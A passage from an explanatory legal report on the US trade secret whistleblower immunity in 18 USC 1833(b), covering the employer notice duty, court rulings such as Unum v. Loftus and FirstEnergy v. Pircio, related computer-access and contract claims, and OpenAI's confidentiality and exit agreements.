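If the company gave the notice, the colleague could owe $30 million plus the company's legal fees. Without the notice, he would owe $10 million under the DTSA, and the court could still order him to stop using the recipe and return his copies.

The colleague benefits from the penalty even though he is no whistleblower, because it applies to any employee who received no notice, whatever he did with the secret. The chemist may not need it, because if her report meets the conditions of the immunity, she owes no damages for a court to double. The penalty could help a whistleblower whose disclosure falls outside the immunity, such as one who went to a journalist. Even without the penalty, though, the company would have to prove that she acted maliciously before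 it could claim exemplary damages.

The DTSA also lets a court award attorney's fees to a defendant if the owner sued in bad faith. Paragraph (b)(3)(C) bars only the employer from recovering fees, so an employee who defeats such a suit can still claim them.

The effect of a missing notice is less clear when the company also sues the rival. The employer loses the two remedies "in an action against an employee" who had no notice. A court would probably apply that penalty only to the claim against the employee, since the rival never had any right to a notice, but the rival might argue that the words cover the whole lawsuit. The largest awards in trade secret cases can be against companies. Higginson (2025), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described an order for Tata Consultancy Services to pay a competitor $56 million in ordinary damages and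 $112 million in exemplary damages. A missing notice in an employee's contract would not obviously reduce such an award.

### Exemplary damages under state law

An employer that gave no notice can probably still get exemplary damages by suing under a state statute. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Homrig, LaHatte and Blacklaws, 2026) reports that most state trade secret statutes allow attorney fees and the same maximum exemplary damages as the DTSA, which is twice the actual damages. Paragraph (b)(3)(C) takes away only awards under two named provisions of the federal Act. Congress expressly extended the immunity to state law, so it is hard to argue that the penalty also covers state law without saying so. BCLP likewise advised that an employer that gave no notice could still sue under state law.

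A Texas case shows how little the federal penalty might then matter. Bar-Z, which makes mobile apps, fired Timothy Patrick in 2018, and he helped a competitor copy its products. He had signed his employment agreement in April 2017, so the notice rule applied. In *BarZ Adventures Inc v. Patrick, et al*, Judge Mazzant (2023) found that Patrick and the other defendants had violated both the federal and Texas statutes. He set actual damages at $740,930.65 and wrote that he was inclined to grant the maximum exemplary damages, about $1.48 million more. He also approved about $458,000 in attorney fees.

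Mazzant relied on Texas law for both additions. The exemplary damages provision requires clear and convincing evidence of willful and malicious misappropriation, and he found that Bar-Z had met that standard. He did not discuss whether Patrick's agreement contained the notice. A missing notice would probably have made no difference, because the federal penalty provision does not mention awards under Texas law. But the defendants did not appear at trial, so nobody argued the point.

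An employer may also have a right to fees under the contract. Claborne's agreement with ChargePoint required him to cover the company's reasonable legal fees if it had to seek relief for a breach. Paragraph (b)(3)(C) does not mention contractual fees either.

### Who enforces the duty?

No agency enforces the notice requirement. The statute imposes no fine for a missing notice and does not let workers sue over one. In 2024, a law firm representing OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that section 1833(b) was among the laws the company's NDAs potentially violated, according to Whistleblower Network News, but that section gives the commission no power to act on a missing notice.

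Some lawyers concluded early on that the notice was optional. The law firm WSGR advised in May 2016 that the Act does not "technically require" it and only limits what an employer can recover. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which says an employer "shall" give notice, but it fairly describes the consequences. JD Supra's *Update Federal Defend Trade Secrets Act* went further and told employers they could choose not to notify anyone. It presented the decision as weighing the burden of giving notice now against the value of a future judgment for punitive damages and fees that the company would probably never collect.

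That reasoning is sound when it comes to collecting damages. Few employees could pay $10 million, so losing the right to another $20 million costs the employer little. An AI engineer with valuable shares may be an exception. But the threat of exemplary damages can push a defendant to settle even if she couldn't pay them.

An employer might also leave out the notice because it does not want employees to report outside the company. Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (2019), written for trade secret owners, acknowledged that the notice "arguably increases the odds of external whistleblowing activity." A company with something to hide therefore has the strongest reason to omit the notice, and the penalty gives it little reason to include it. However, adding a notice to a standard form costs almost nothing, and law firms such as Fisher Phillips and BCLP urged their clients to do so.

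A missing notice does not appear to have changed what an employer recovered in any published ruling. One reason may be that employers can also seek remedies under state law. Another may be that the issue comes up only after an employer has won and persuaded the court that the employee acted maliciously. It is also hard to tell how many employers comply, because most employment contracts are private and employers do not have to file them with anyone.

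### What AI companies tell their staff

For the same reason, outsiders know more about AI companies' published policies than about the contracts their employees sign. OpenAI has written publicly that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures."

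Those words allow for the immunity, but an employee would not learn from them to whom she may disclose a trade secret or on what conditions. If a contract contained only this phrase, a court could reasonably doubt that it gave notice "of the immunity."

OpenAI could instead rely on a cross-reference to its published Raising Concerns Policy, which is the sort of document that paragraph (b)(3)(B) describes. The policy covers potential misconduct and AI safety concerns, forbids retaliation and has a section on external reporting. If an employee has received the policy and her confidentiality agreement refers to it, the company has a good argument that it has complied. At the start of the policy, OpenAI asks employees to raise concerns through ordinary dialogue "whenever possible." This is a reasonable request, but employees do not have to try internal channels first to qualify for the immunity.

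Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has since updated the policy, after Anthropic took similar steps. Drew adds that both companies and other AI developers had lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That objection is weaker against section 1833(b), which protects only confidential reports and sealed filings.

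AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, cautions that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so expressly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Congress created the immunity, so a company cannot withdraw it by revising a policy. But an employee who relies on a policy's broader promises, for example by raising a safety concern that involves no suspected violation of law, may be unable to enforce them.

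## How have American courts applied the immunity?

American judges have seldom dismissed a lawsuit at the start because of the immunity. Most treat it as an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove, often only after both sides have gathered evidence. An employee who did what section 1833(b) allows may therefore spend months defending a lawsuit before a judge agrees that she is immune.

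In each of the five main cases, the employee filed a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out a claim at the outset because it would fail even if every fact alleged in it were true. The judge looks mainly at the company's account of the facts and hears no witnesses. Two of the five employees won.

| Case | What the employee took | Who received it | Motion to dismiss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
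| *Unum v. Loftus* (Massachusetts, 2016) | Boxes and bags of documents, and a laptop | His lawyer | Denied | The complaint did not show what he took, whether his lawyer had all of it, or what else he planned to do with it |
| *Christian v. Lannett* (Pennsylvania, 2018) | More than 22,000 pages | Her lawyers, who produced them to Lannett | Granted | She disclosed them under a court order in her own discrimination lawsuit |
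| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (California, 2018) | Dozens of documents, and photographs | A state licensing board | Denied | The complaint did not show what she had reported or whether she did so in confidence |
| *Argos v. Young* (Georgia, 2019) | Printed and photographed documents, and recordings | His lawyer, for a whistleblower lawsuit | Denied | Much of the material allegedly had nothing to do with that lawsuit |
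| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (Ohio, 2021) | 57 files | His lawyer, who passed them to a federal agency | Granted | A letter attached to the complaint showed that only his lawyer and officials had them |

All five rulings come from federal district courts, so they do not bind other judges.

### The missing facts in Unum

Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. In September 2016, Unum's in-house lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Security cameras then recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and a shopping bag full of documents. He later returned his laptop but kept the documents.

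Loftus's lawyer wrote to Unum that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries into the company, and that Loftus had secured them so nobody could destroy them. On October 21, the lawyer added that Loftus had handed them over to get advice on his own legal position and on whether Unum was complying with a settlement with regulators. Unum sued four days later.

Judge Timothy Hillman denied the motion to dismiss on December 6. *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) quotes his requirement that the complaint and a few other permitted sources, such as public records, establish the defense "with certitude." They did not, because Hillman could not tell which documents Loftus had taken, what they contained or whether the lawyer had all of them. He also could not tell whether Loftus "used, is using, or plans to use" them for anything besides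 investigating a violation. Loftus had not filed any lawsuit that the documents might support.

The docket on PacerMonitor, a website that tracks court filings, shows that the parties agreed to dismiss the suit in February 2017. The case ended before these gaps were filled, and no court decided whether Loftus was immune.

### Should the immunity prevent the lawsuit itself?

Menell criticized the ruling a month later in his post on CLS Blue Sky Blog because he thinks an immunity should prevent the lawsuit itself. He cited *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), a Supreme Court case about qualified immunity, which protects police officers and other officials from some claims for damages. The Court called qualified immunity an "immunity from suit" rather than a "mere defense" and said that judges should decide as early as possible whether it applies. Menell also quoted Senator Grassley's promise that whistleblowers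 "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft."

Menell proposed a different way to divide the burden of proof. The employee would swear that she disclosed the secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The company's trade secret claim would then end unless it had concrete evidence that she had shared the secret with someone else or for some other purpose. Menell thought that Loftus should have won on this basis and that Unum should have paid his legal fees.

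His criticism is strongest on Hillman's point about the lack of a whistleblower lawsuit. Neither the company nor another judge would normally know about a sealed False Claims Act lawsuit. A person who reports to a regulator may never sue. Someone who has just taken her evidence to a lawyer usually does not yet know whether she has a case, and the immunity is supposed to cover her while she finds out.

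Menell also objected to an injunction that Hillman granted on a separate claim about Unum's ownership of the documents. Loftus and his lawyer had to give the documents to the court and destroy their copies. Without the court's permission, they could not pass any to a third party, a term Menell took to include the government. They also had to state under oath whether anyone else already had the documents. A company could use that statement to learn about a confidential government investigation. Troutman notes that the court answered one of these problems by saying Loftus could ask for the documents again in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. That would help him in a lawsuit but not in making a report.

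The courts have a good answer to Menell's main argument, however, which is that calling something an immunity does not settle who has to prove it. In *Gomez v. Toledo* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even qualified immunity, which Menell uses as his comparison, is a defense that the official has to raise. Judge J. Philip Calabrese, who ruled for the employee in *FirstEnergy*, also had no doubt that the section 1833(b) immunity is an affirmative defense. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in 2024 that courts had regularly reached this conclusion, and quoted *Knox Trailers v. Maples*, a 2022 ruling from Tennessee: "entitlement to the immunity must be established by the defendant."

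The statute's wording does not rule out this approach. A person is immune only for a disclosure that meets the conditions, so somebody has to show that it did. Menell's best textual support is section 1833(a)(2), which says the chapter does not create a private right to sue over a protected disclosure. But that clause covers disclosures made "in accordance with subsection (b)," so here too a judge must decide whether the disclosure met the conditions before applying it.

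There are also practical reasons to put the burden on the employee. She knows what she took, who has it and why she took it, while the company may know only that files are missing. If a court dismissed the case on her word alone, a thief could send one copy to a lawyer and another to a competitor, and the company might never get the chance to discover the second.

Menell's proposal partly deals with this danger, because it requires an oath and lets the company respond with evidence. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally can't consider sworn statements outside the complaint. The docket also lists no affidavit from Loftus until December 7, the day after the ruling, so Hillman had no sworn account from him to test. Foley & Lardner suggests the result might have been different if Loftus had first answered the complaint and then asked for judgment based on both documents.

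An early motion for summary judgment would fit Menell's proposal better. In such a motion, a party asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. The employee could submit her sworn statement, and the judge could limit the first round of discovery to who received the documents. She would still face a lawsuit, but it could be much shorter. A judge can therefore treat the immunity as an affirmative defense and still deal with it early.

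### Why FirstEnergy ended early

In the summer of 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, Larry Householder, in a corruption case that implicated a former subsidiary of FirstEnergy, an electricity company. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that tested FirstEnergy's internal controls. Clearsulting dismissed him on July 30. According to the two companies, he then downloaded 57 confidential files from a workspace they shared. He gave the files to a lawyer, who turned them over to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

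Clearsulting told Pircio on August 20 to delete whatever he had taken. His lawyer replied the next day that the documents had gone to a government agency and that Pircio had not shared anything "with anyone other than his counsel and, through his counsel, with government officials."

The companies attached this letter to their complaint and asked the court to declare that Pircio could not rely on the immunity, although they later stopped defending that request. Calabrese's opinion in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, explains that a judge can dismiss a claim because of an affirmative defense if the plaintiff's own allegations show that the defense succeeds. Because the companies had attached the letter, it was part of the complaint, and it accounted for everyone who had received the files. The companies replied that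 discovery might reveal another purpose. Calabrese answered that discovery "is not a fishing expedition" and that they had alleged no facts suggesting another purpose.

Loftus's lawyer had also written letters before the lawsuit. But in the passages that Menell quotes, the lawyer does not say that Loftus had kept the documents from everyone else, or claim to have all of them. Those were two of the gaps that troubled Hillman. Pircio's lawyer had closely followed the language of section 1833(b) and left no such gaps.

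The two judges also treated gaps in the complaints differently. Hillman read them in Unum's favor because Loftus had to establish his defense with certainty, whereas Calabrese expected the companies to allege some fact suggesting that Pircio had gone beyond a protected report.

Calabrese's ruling is open to challenge because a company might attach an employee's letter to show what he claimed, without accepting that the claim was true. Another judge could reasonably refuse to treat a statement by the employee's own lawyer as proof of where the files went. Calabrese himself called the situation an "unusual circumstance."

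Companies can also learn from FirstEnergy's mistake and leave such letters out of their complaints. A judge may still consider a document that the defendant supplies if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claims, but a careful company could describe the missing files without mentioning the correspondence.

The lesson for the chemist who reported the solvent is that her lawyer should answer any demand from the company precisely, stating who has the recipe, that nobody else has received it, and that she disclosed it only to report a suspected violation. The company would also learn from this reply that she has gone to the authorities, which she may have wanted to hide.

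### Does it matter who sues first?

In 2019, Troutman advised companies to act quickly, because the side that files first largely controls the facts the judge sees. Unum and 1-800 Remodel both sued before their employees did, and neither complaint contained enough about the whistleblowing to prove the immunity.

Wendy Christian, by contrast, had already sued her former employer, the drug maker Lannett, when her immunity came up. Lannett had dismissed her in January 2015, and her suit alleged sex and disability discrimination. During discovery, her lawyers produced more than 22,000 pages that she had kept after her dismissal, and Lannett responded by counterclaiming under the DTSA. The judge could see from Christian's complaint which laws she accused Lannett of breaking.

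The judge dismissed the counterclaim because the plaintiff had disclosed the documents to her lawyers "pursuant to a discovery Order of this Court" (Mintz, *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time*). Lannett also had not alleged anything to suggest that the lawyers would show the documents to anyone except Lannett, which already owned the secrets.

*Christian* is a narrow precedent. The judge had to consider only what Christian gave her lawyers after the DTSA took effect in May 2016, because she had taken the documents before then and her alleged disclosure to her husband dated from 2013. Calabrese found that the case offered no guidance on the immunity.

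Handing over documents in discovery is not always safe either. *Dismissal Denied in California DTSA Case Involving Production of Alleged Trade Secret* (Murray, 2020) describes a claim against Gooding & Co. for giving a third party a confidential list of valuable cars during discovery in another lawsuit. A federal court let the claim go ahead. As a company, Gooding could not have used the immunity anyway, because the immunity protects only individuals.

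In other cases, filing first was not enough. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), an employer accused a former employee, who was suing for disability discrimination, of emailing confidential documents to his personal account. Like Christian, he was the plaintiff and in the same Pennsylvania district, but he lost his motion to dismiss. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio explains that the filings did not establish what he had taken, whether his lawyer had received it, or whether he took it to investigate unlawful conduct. Christopher Young also lost, although he had filed a whistleblower lawsuit about five years before Argos sued him. Pircio won even though the companies had sued first.

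The content of the court papers therefore seems to matter more than who files first. Suing first helps an employee mainly by putting her own account before the judge. This is awkward for the people Congress most wanted to protect, because someone who reports quietly to an agency, as the statute encourages, leaves almost no public record of the report.

### Grievances, rewards and "solely"

Companies often argue that an employee had some motive besides reporting a violation. Pircio had just lost his job, and the companies argued at the hearing that his motives were not pure. Calabrese wrote that this made no difference, because the complaint did not allege that he had disclosed the files more widely than section 1833(b) allows. On this approach, "solely" mainly concerns where the information went and what it was for.

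In *Unum*, Hillman also wanted to know what Loftus planned to do with the documents. This approach is harder on employees, because it is difficult for them to prove they have no other plans. Menell complained that it would let a company force a whistleblower through a lawsuit just by disputing the whistleblower's reasons for going to a lawyer.

An employee can qualify for the immunity while pursuing a personal claim against the employer. Christian sued over her own treatment at work, and the court still accepted that her disclosure qualified. If seeking compensation for oneself counted as a second purpose, the court should have denied her the immunity.

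According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Bodor had threatened to bring a sex discrimination claim, and 1-800 Remodel refused to settle. She filed a discrimination charge and then complained to a state agency, using confidential information from her job. When she learned that the company was investigating whether she had overstated her hours, she emailed documents to herself, photographed others and deleted information from her work account. The judge did not hold that her dispute with the company ruled out the immunity, although a company could easily portray her conduct as an attempt to gain leverage. The motion failed because the complaint did not show what she had reported or whether she had done so in confidence.

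The prospect of a reward has been less of an obstacle to immunity than the word "solely" might suggest. Both Young and Pircio might have hoped for one, since Young had sued Argos, a concrete company, on the government's behalf over alleged price fixing, and Pircio's files went to the SEC. Calabrese did not discuss that possibility when he found that Pircio qualified. According to Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), the judge in *Argos* ruled against Young on other grounds, because Argos alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with price fixing.

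Employees face a greater risk from taking too many documents than from hoping for a reward. In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), a federal court in Missouri also refused to dismiss a claim, because an employee had kept thousands of documents and "arguably only a fraction" related to the alleged violations, as WilmerHale reports. The court also described his conduct as "retention." Section 1833(b) protects only disclosure, so it gives no immunity for files that a person keeps at home and shows to nobody.

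Berman Fink Van Horn considered the *Argos* ruling sound on the facts before the judge but warned that, under its reasoning, a company could defeat the immunity at the start of almost any case by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. The firm also suspected that Argos might have been retaliating, since it waited several years after the court unsealed Young's lawsuit before suing him.

Suppose the chemist gives her lawyer the coating recipe, the waste records and a customer list that has nothing to do with the solvent. A judge could hold that she is immune for the recipe and the records but not for the list. This would fit the statute, which grants immunity for "the disclosure of a trade secret" and does not require every document she hands over to qualify. Carelessly including the list would then not expose her to liability for the whole report.

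Even this may be too much to ask of her. People consult lawyers partly because they do not know which documents matter, and reading a doubtful file may be part of "investigating." Menell points out that some courts before 2016 required whistleblowers to show that they had provided only relevant information, and that this was one of the burdens the immunity was meant to remove. Still, taking a few doubtful pages is easier to defend than taking thousands.

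### What counts as "in confidence"

*Bodor* is the most useful ruling on confidentiality, although it settles little. Troutman identifies the agency that received her complaints as California's Contractors State License Board, whose staff are presumably government officials and therefore permitted recipients. The judge still could not tell whether she had made the complaints "in confidence," so sending a secret to an official does not by itself prove that it was sent confidentially.

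Confidentiality is easier to show when the secret goes through a lawyer. Calabrese accepted that Pircio had made a protected disclosure without asking whether the SEC had promised to keep the files secret. His ruling also supports the view that an employee can disclose information to the government "indirectly" through a lawyer. An employee who reports directly can make her position safer by asking for confidentiality in writing and keeping a copy of the request.

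### Copying files and using them later

FirstEnergy and Clearsulting also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. They alleged that Pircio had opened files he did not need for his work, and that this was misappropriation whatever he did with them afterwards.

Calabrese rejected the argument. An acquisition is misappropriation only if someone used "improper means," and the statute's list of such means does not include exceeding one's permission to open files. Calabrese added that it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower who discloses a secret to the government but hold him liable for acquiring it. He also held that paragraph (b)(5), which preserves liability for acts such as unlawful access, in his view leaves room for claims under other laws and does not narrow the immunity.

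This is a generous reading, and other judges may not adopt it. The word "includes" introduces the list of acts in the definition of "improper means", which suggests the list is not complete. A company could also argue that copying files after being dismissed breaches a duty of secrecy, and such a breach is on the list. Troutman concluded in 2019 that the immunity does not cover the way a whistleblower acquires a secret, although it noted that no court had yet ruled on paragraph (b)(5).

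Courts have been stricter about people who use the secrets for other purposes. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a federal court in Utah held that the immunity covered disclosures to lawyers and the Department of Justice about suspected health care fraud, but not the alleged use of the same information to attract patients and encourage malpractice claims. Calabrese agreed with that distinction. He mentioned a decision by the region's federal appeals court that did not address the immunity, but his citation is from 2019, before the Utah ruling.

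The same distinction could matter to Young, who joined a competitor after Argos dismissed him. Even if the immunity protected everything he gave his lawyer, it would not allow him to use Argos's secrets in his new job.

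## What can a protected discloser still be sued or prosecuted for?

A whistleblower can be immune under section 1833(b) and still lose a lawsuit over the same documents. The immunity covers "the disclosure of a trade secret," so a company can still object to how she got the documents or to her keeping them. It also covers only liability under "trade secret law," so the company can still sue under property, contract or computer-crime law. Only two of the six claims FirstEnergy and Clearsulting made against Michael Pircio were under trade secret statutes.

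Suppose the chemist saves the coating recipe and the waste records to a memory stick and takes it home. She gives a copy to her lawyer, who passes it to the state inspector in confidence. The company then demands the stick back, and she refuses. She is immune from liability for the disclosures to her lawyer and the inspector, but the company can still try to sue her for copying the files, taking them home and refusing to return them.

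### Does the immunity cover taking the documents?

Judge Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the companies could not use trade secret law to punish Pircio for acquiring what he was immune for disclosing. He reasoned in part that paragraph (b)(5) refers to "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means," whereas the definition of misappropriation refers to "improper means." He inferred that the phrases mean different things, and that (b)(5) leaves room for claims under laws like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. He found no earlier decision that directly addressed the issue.

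Menell similarly wrote on CLS Blue Sky Blog that employees "may share company documents with their attorneys" in confidence. That permission would be of little use if copying the documents were itself misappropriation.

Troutman, advising trade secret owners, reads (b)(5) as distinguishing between disclosing a secret and acquiring it. The subsection never mentions acquisition, which gives this reading some support. An owner could add that the immunity is valuable even without a right to copy, because the chemist could tell the inspector what she remembers and where the company keeps its waste records, and he could order the company to produce them.

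But the records might be gone by then, which was Loftus's stated reason for taking Unum's documents. An inspector may also ignore an accusation without supporting documents. Calabrese's reading is the better one for files that an employee could already open in her job, because she learned their contents properly, but it is less convincing for files she had no right to open. Neither reading gives the chemist a right to keep the memory stick once her lawyer and the inspector have copies.

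Prosecutors could also try to charge a discloser for copying a secret rather than for disclosing it. The theft offense in section 1832, printed in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, covers copying and downloading a secret as well as communicating it, and carries up to 10 years in prison. But someone making a sincere report would still lack the intent that the offense requires.

### Conversion

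Unum sued Loftus under trade secret law and for conversion, the wrongful taking or keeping of another person's property. According to *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense*, he conceded at the hearing that the company had a "colorable," or plausible, conversion claim. Judge Hillman granted an injunction on that claim alone, without deciding whether Unum was likely to win on trade secrets. Loftus would therefore have had to hand over the documents even with a perfect immunity defense.

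Menell argued that Hillman should have dismissed the trade secret claims and that the conversion claim would then have lost its basis for being in federal court. Unum could still have brought that claim in a Massachusetts court. Similarly, in Pircio's case, Calabrese rejected the federal claims and left the remaining Ohio-law claims to the state courts.

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that nearly every state has adopted, displaces other tort claims for misappropriation of a trade secret. A company in one of those states may therefore be unable to sue for conversion over copied information. Massachusetts had not adopted the model law when Unum sued. Even where the model law applies, a claim over physical property, such as a laptop or the only signed copy of a report, is more likely to survive. The chemist would reduce this risk by leaving originals where they are and returning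 the company's equipment promptly.

### Breaking workplace computer rules

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access," and it also allows civil suits. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The most serious violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

Section 1833(b) probably provides no defense to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2018, the judge in *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* allowed a CFAA claim to continue against an employee who had taken a laptop without permission and forwarded confidential documents to her personal email. Troutman reports that the judge noted the employee had not shown the CFAA to be a "trade secret law." Pircio did not argue that his immunity extended to the CFAA claim.

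Whistleblowers are safer now because courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had accepted money to look up a woman's license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into the database even though his reason for using it was improper. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from an area of the computer that is off limits to him, such as a particular folder or database.

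The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test. If the chemist's login opens the folder of waste records, the gate is up, and she does not commit a federal crime by reading them for a purpose her employer dislikes. But the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether written policies do too.

The Third Circuit answered much of that question for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau; Jamie Badaczewski* (2025). Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection company, was at home with COVID in January 2021 and needed a password to renew a state license. She gave her login to a colleague, Badaczewski, who opened a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords on the company's system and later emailed it to her. Company policies forbade sharing logins and storing passwords in readable form.

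Durenleau and Badaczewski had both complained of sexual harassment. Durenleau resigned in February, and her lawyer threatened to sue. The company fired Badaczewski in March. In April, it sued Durenleau under the CFAA, and it soon added Badaczewski as a defendant, along with claims for trade secret theft, conspiracy, disloyalty and fraud. The Third Circuit remarked that the suit looked preemptive or even retaliatory.

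The court held that current employees do not violate the CFAA by breaching workplace computer policies, "absent evidence of code-based hacking." It also held that the passwords were not trade secrets, because they had no economic value apart from the information they protected. The women defeated all of the company's claims, but only in August 2025, more than four years after the suit began.

The ruling helps an employee who emails a file to herself or plugs in a forbidden memory stick, but not a person who logs in after leaving the company. The Third Circuit distinguished a 2015 case in which the Sixth Circuit held that a fired contractor acted without authorization when he logged on to a client's system after being told to stay away from the client.

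Pircio's win on the CFAA claim looks fragile because he allegedly downloaded the 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him. Calabrese rejected the claim because the companies alleged that Pircio had misused permissions he already had, and because Clearsulting's lawyer conceded that he was not a hacker. A company that had shut off his account, or that argued his permission ended with his job, would have had a stronger case.

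Guessing a manager's password is also legally riskier than anything Durenleau and Badaczewski did. Badaczewski used a colleague's login with that colleague's permission. If the chemist guesses her manager's password to open records that her own login cannot, she gets past a technical barrier without anyone's consent. This is the clearest example of the "unlawful access" that paragraph (b)(5) leaves punishable.

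State computer laws can be broader than the CFAA. Ohio makes it a crime to access a computer network beyond one's authority and lets victims of crimes sue for damages. Calabrese did not decide the claim against Pircio under that law.

### Breach of contract and disloyalty

The Third Circuit rejected the CFAA claims and pointed employers toward contract and tort law, which are a more realistic threat to most whistleblowers. Pircio had promised not to disclose confidential information outside Clearsulting, to open only the client information he needed for his job, and to return everything on request or when he left. His report to a lawyer broke the first promise as written. If he opened files unrelated to his work, he also broke the second.

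Calabrese held that Clearsulting could not sue over the protected report, citing both the text of section 1833(b) and the fact that Pircio's contract incorporated that section. If the statute alone blocks the contract claim, every employee benefits, but if the contract's wording was essential, the protection depends on what the employer put in the agreement.

The notice that employers must give could therefore help the chemist if the company sues for breach of contract, because a clause that incorporates the immunity gives her a second defense. Without such a clause, she has to persuade a court that a contract claim over a secret arises under "trade secret law," which is a strained reading. Her better argument is that Congress wrote the immunity largely because companies were using NDAs to stop people from reporting crimes, and that a company should not be able to avoid the immunity by suing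 for breach of contract instead of misappropriation.

Calabrese let Clearsulting pursue any breach that fell outside the immunity and did not depend on the CFAA. The promise to return documents is an obvious candidate, since the immunity does not mention keeping documents.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract because enforcing it would harm the public. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American law usually lets adults sign away whatever rights they choose, unless the contract violates an important public policy, and that courts sometimes use this exception to protect whistleblowers. A whistleblower's case is strongest when an NDA would stop her from telling the authorities about a crime, and weaker if she went to a newspaper or took far more material than she needed.

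In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a whistleblower because of how much she had taken. Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data before bringing a False Claims Act suit, and the court upheld judgment for the company on its contract claim. It did not decide whether whistleblowers have a public policy exception, but said that anyone relying on one would have to show why she reasonably needed the documents. The chemist could meet that test for the waste records, but not for the company's entire research drive.

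State law may offer firmer protection. LawAI notes that California prohibits employers from adopting policies that prevent employees from reporting legal violations. Elsewhere, an employee may have to guess how a judge will weigh the competing interests. LawAI adds that an NDA can deter her even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it.

A claim for disloyalty is harder for the company to win. Under Pennsylvania law, as the Third Circuit described it, employees must not compete with their employer, help its competitors or use its confidential information for their own or anyone else's purposes. The court found that nearly all the cases the employer cited involved some form of competition, and that none treated a breach of workplace policy as disloyalty by itself. This makes it harder for a company to argue that reporting to a regulator is a disloyal use of confidential information,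 and it puts an employee who copies files for a regulator in a much better position than one who copies them for a new employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a restrictive agreement and giving up equity they had already earned. According to LawAI, the terms would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even if they relied only on public facts.

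Section 1833(b) offers little protection against an agreement that lets a company withhold equity from someone who criticizes it. Criticism based on public facts does not disclose a trade secret, so the immunity does not apply. The immunity also protects a person only from being held liable, and a company can withhold equity without suing anyone.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17(a), as reproduced by FindLaw, addresses part of the problem. It forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the commission's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. The rule exempts some agreements about information from the legal representation of a client.

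The rule applies to any "person," so it covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones. It does not require the information to be a trade secret. An agreement's wording alone can violate it. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC penalized the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had silenced.

But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would not help the chemist when she writes to the state environmental inspector. She could use it if the coating company had told investors that it complied with environmental law and she reported that statement to the SEC as false.

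OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a formal complaint to the SEC and a letter of July 1, 2024 to its chair, Gary Gensler. They alleged that the company's agreements discouraged reports to regulators, made employees give up whistleblower awards and required them to tell OpenAI about contacts with the government (Nicodemus, 2024). In the letter, they also accused the company of requiring employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Senator Grassley, who had co-sponsored the section 1833(b) immunity, received a copy of the letter. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he said the agreements appeared to have a "chilling effect" and had to change.

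By then OpenAI had already apologized for the exit terms and promised to remove them from future contracts. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint, so the claim that OpenAI broke the rule remains an allegation.

The chances of such a complaint succeeding have probably fallen. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17 under the current administration and awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in fiscal year 2025, far less than in previous years. But the commission has not abandoned the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a settled case against the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting. Debevoise still advises companies to check their severance agreements, codes of conduct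 and training materials for language that could break the rule.

### Orders to return or seize documents

A whistleblower may have to give up her evidence long before a court decides whether she is liable. In *Unum*, Judge Hillman's order put Loftus's documents in the court's custody and barred him and his lawyer from keeping copies or passing anything on without permission.

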